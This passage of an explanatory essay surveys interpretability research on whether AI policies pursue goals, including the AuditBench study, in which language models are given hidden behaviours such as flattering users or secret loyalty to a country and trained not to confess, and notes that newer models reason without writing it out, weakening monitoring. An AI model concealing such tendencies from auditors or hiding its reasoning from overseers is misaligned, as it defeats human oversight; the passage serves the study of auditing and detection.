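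Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change from the network's activity during play made the policy much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the change had no effect. This result is harder to explain. The researchers could therefore partly control the policy without fully understanding how it uses the cheese's position.

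A network can keep track of a target without planning how to reach it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a policy that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The policy is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model for predicting the results of its moves.

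Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They were far more accurate than similar probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the policy appeared to form an obvious route, detect that it wouldn't work and replace it. When the researchers made the policy wait for five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if it was using the time to improve a plan.

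The researchers then tested whether these internal routes determine what the policy does, using 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The policy normally chose the short route. They altered its activity so that the network represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. When they did this in the last layer, the policy solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random alterations of similar size. In the first layer, the effect on boxes was weaker, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random alterations.

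The Sokoban experiment is better evidence of a goal in the strong sense, which requires a policy to choose actions by predicting their outcomes. The maze policy might only be attracted to nearby cheese. But even the Sokoban experiment doesn't distinguish a policy whose goal is to put boxes on targets from a reward-seeker that puts them there because it expects a reward, since both would plan the same routes.

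### Auditing models whose secrets are known

When researchers find something inside a language model, they have no independent description of the model to check it against. One solution is to give a model a hidden tendency and see whether an investigator who hasn't been told what it is can discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country.

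The researchers taught half the models their behaviour with example conversations, and the other half with 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained every model not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions directly. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with its target and use one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

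With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0% by having an auxiliary model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped less. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. One tool, which altered the target's activity to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

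The investigator caused some of this failure. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping, because the investigator used it too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or did not turn it into a hypothesis. A better investigator might therefore get more from the same tools. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target, so the findings may be a poor guide to motives that arise on their own during reinforcement learning. Discovering that a model flatters users also does not show why it does so.

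Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. They train one to turn a pattern of activity into a written description and the other to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, and they reward the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with this tool did better than those without it, even when they could not see the model's training data.

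The network that writes the descriptions is itself a policy trained on a proxy reward. Its designers want descriptions that are true and easy to understand, but it is rewarded when the other network can recover the activity from them. The reward seems to serve the designers' aim fairly well, since the descriptions became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still checked their main findings by independent methods, and any such description used as evidence of a goal needs the same check.

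Anthropic's interpretability team spent years aiming to fully understand the internal workings of networks, but now prioritises tools that can help with safety soon. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that models' replies and written reasoning may reveal less as the models improve. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team already monitors models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

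Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about understanding networks directly. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in a well-known early image model were easy to interpret, but with ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% are. If this is true of networks in general, it should become easier to find a target that a network represents. Researchers would still have to find out whether the network uses that target to choose actions, as they did with the cheese.

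### Which evidence supports which claim

Changing the cheese channels changes where the maze policy goes, which supports the claim that the policy pursues cheese. It supports a claim about the policy's function less directly. Another policy, rewarded for reaching a dish that always had cheese on it, might learn identical channels, but on the selected-effects theory their function would be to lead it to the dish. To tell the two policies apart, we would have to know what each was rewarded for.

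On the present-capacity account, the experiments are direct evidence that the channels have the function of tracking the cheese, because they measure what the channels contribute to the policy's ability to reach it.

Inspection can also help with claims about selection if researchers have saved versions of the network during training. Bush and colleagues examined versions saved every million moves during the first 50 million. Extra time began to help the Sokoban policy solve more levels at about the point in training when the routes became readable in its network. This fits the idea that training strengthened the planning because planning helped to solve puzzles, although the timing alone does not prove it.

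| Evidence | What it can best establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code and training record | Which effects training selected for | Which features the policy learned to follow |
| Designers' documents | What the makers intended the policy to do | Whether it does so, and what users later adopt it for |
| Behaviour in separating tests | Which of the tested objectives best predicts what it does | Untested objectives, and unfamiliar or unrecognised situations |
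| Internal activity, with experiments that alter it | What the policy represents and uses to choose actions, and what its parts contribute | Why training kept those parts, and what anyone wanted from them |

Suppose someone claims that an assistant's function is to earn high ratings, and researchers find nothing in its network that represents ratings. This finding counts against the claim that the assistant is a reward-seeker. It does not refute the claim that training kept the assistant's habits because they earned high ratings, which depends on the reward code and the training record. Finding a representation of ratings would not establish that claim either, since the assistant might have learned about ratings from its pre-training text and never used the information to choose a reply.
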